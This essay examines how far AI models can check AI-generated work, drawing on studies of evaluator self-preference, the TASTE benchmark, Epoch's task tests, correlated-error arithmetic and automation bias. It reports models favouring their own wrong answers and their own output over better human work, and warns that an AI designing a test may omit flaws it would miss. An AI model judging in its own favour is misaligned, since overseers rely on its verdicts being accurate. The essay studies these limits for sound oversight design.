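A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this using questions with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. But when a strong model had got a question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer to a correct one. Letting models reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

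Using a model from another company to review code is therefore a reasonable precaution, though it does not make the reviewer independent. A person may be a better second checker than a more accurate AI. If the first AI misses 20% of flaws and a person independently misses 40%, 8% of flaws get past both. With two AIs that each miss 20%, and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% get past both. But people also find subtle flaws difficult, and a correlation of only 0.2 between the person's misses and the AI's would raise the 8% to about 12%.

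### Work with no answer key

No test or proof can settle some of the questions checkers face, such as which research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

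The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance (50%) with only 92 pairs. The other models did about as well as guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so general progress in AI over those months did not improve judgement on this test.

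Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected, so better instructions could close part of the gap.

The test covers a narrow kind of judgement. An AI model wrote all the proposals, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. The experts were also less consistent than the 77% suggests, since their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

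Anthropic explains that for work this hard to verify, researchers have to use human judgement as the standard. An organisation therefore needs capable human experts to find out whether an AI judge can replace them, and if those experts lost their skill, the test would become less informative.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges them by the standard it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round reached the standard for an employee on any task. The leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had averaged 65% of the available marks.

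The finding most relevant to checking is that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and a model with no work of its own in the comparison might have chosen better. But the models were also poor at picking out the key findings in research, which any reviewer of research has to do.

### False confidence and tired reviewers

The formula for correlated errors shows how using AI to verify AI could create the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues warn about. Suppose a system contains 1,000 flaws, the first AI checker misses 200 of them, and a company runs a second checker to estimate how many were missed. If the second checker also misses 20% of flaws, and its errors are independent of the first's, it will find 160 of the 200. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will find only 80. A manager who assumes the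 second checker caught 80% of the remaining flaws will then conclude that the first missed 100, half the true number.

The warning is right about the danger of relying on a similar AI to measure how good an AI checker is, but it is less convincing as a reason not to use AI checkers at all. The second checker still removed 80 flaws that would otherwise have remained, and proof checkers do not have this problem.

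AI checkers should also be compared with the human checking that organisations actually get. If an AI reviewer misses 20% of flaws, a person who then approves the change without reading it leaves all of them in place. A second AI would reduce the share missed to 12%, even if its misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first AI's. A person whose misses are independent of the first AI's must catch more than 40% of flaws to do better. An attentive expert may well manage this, but a tired reviewer with a long queue may not, and the frequency of silent approvals suggests that many human reviews are quick.

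People may also check less carefully because an AI has already checked. Suppose the AI catches 80% of flaws. A reviewer who would catch 60% of the rest without seeing the AI's verdict might catch only 20% after seeing "no problems found". Together they would then miss 16% of all flaws instead of 8%. Experiments on automation bias make this a realistic concern. A company can reduce the risk by having people record their verdict before they see the AI's, at least on some of the work.

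### Which work to give to whom

The evidence supports dividing the work by how precisely people can define a good result.

| Type of work | What AI and other software can do | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and properties that people can state exactly | Write the proof and check every step | Confirm that the statement and assumptions are the right ones |
| Behaviour that shows up quickly in tests | Write and run many more tests than people would | Decide what should happen in unusual cases |
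| Ordinary code without a specification | Review every change first | Review risky changes, the design and a random sample |
| Possible security flaws | Search for them and suggest fixes | Judge how serious they are and approve the fixes |
| Research plans and other expert judgements | Raise points for an expert to consider | Make the decision |

People can save the most work in the first two rows, because one person's decision about what a program must do can apply to any number of later versions. They save less where AI raises concerns that people have to assess one by one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a case in between. Logic bugs violate the unwritten rules of how a program should work, for example by showing one customer another customer's order, and they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. The researchers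 tried four ways of using AI models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. AI can evidently help without a formal specification, but someone who knows the program may have to confirm that an unwritten rule has been broken.

People can contribute even when an AI is better at finding faults. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs in code as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. That favours using people to filter out false alarms, at least until AI models raise fewer of them.

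These boundaries will move as models improve, so an organisation needs its own measurements. If it already plants known flaws to keep reviewers alert, it can have AI and human checkers examine the same sample separately, then count how many flaws each misses and how many both miss. The last number is the one that matters when deciding whether a human check still adds anything. The planted flaws should include kinds that AI models find difficult, and people will have to choose those, because an AI that designs the test may leave out flaws it would overlook.
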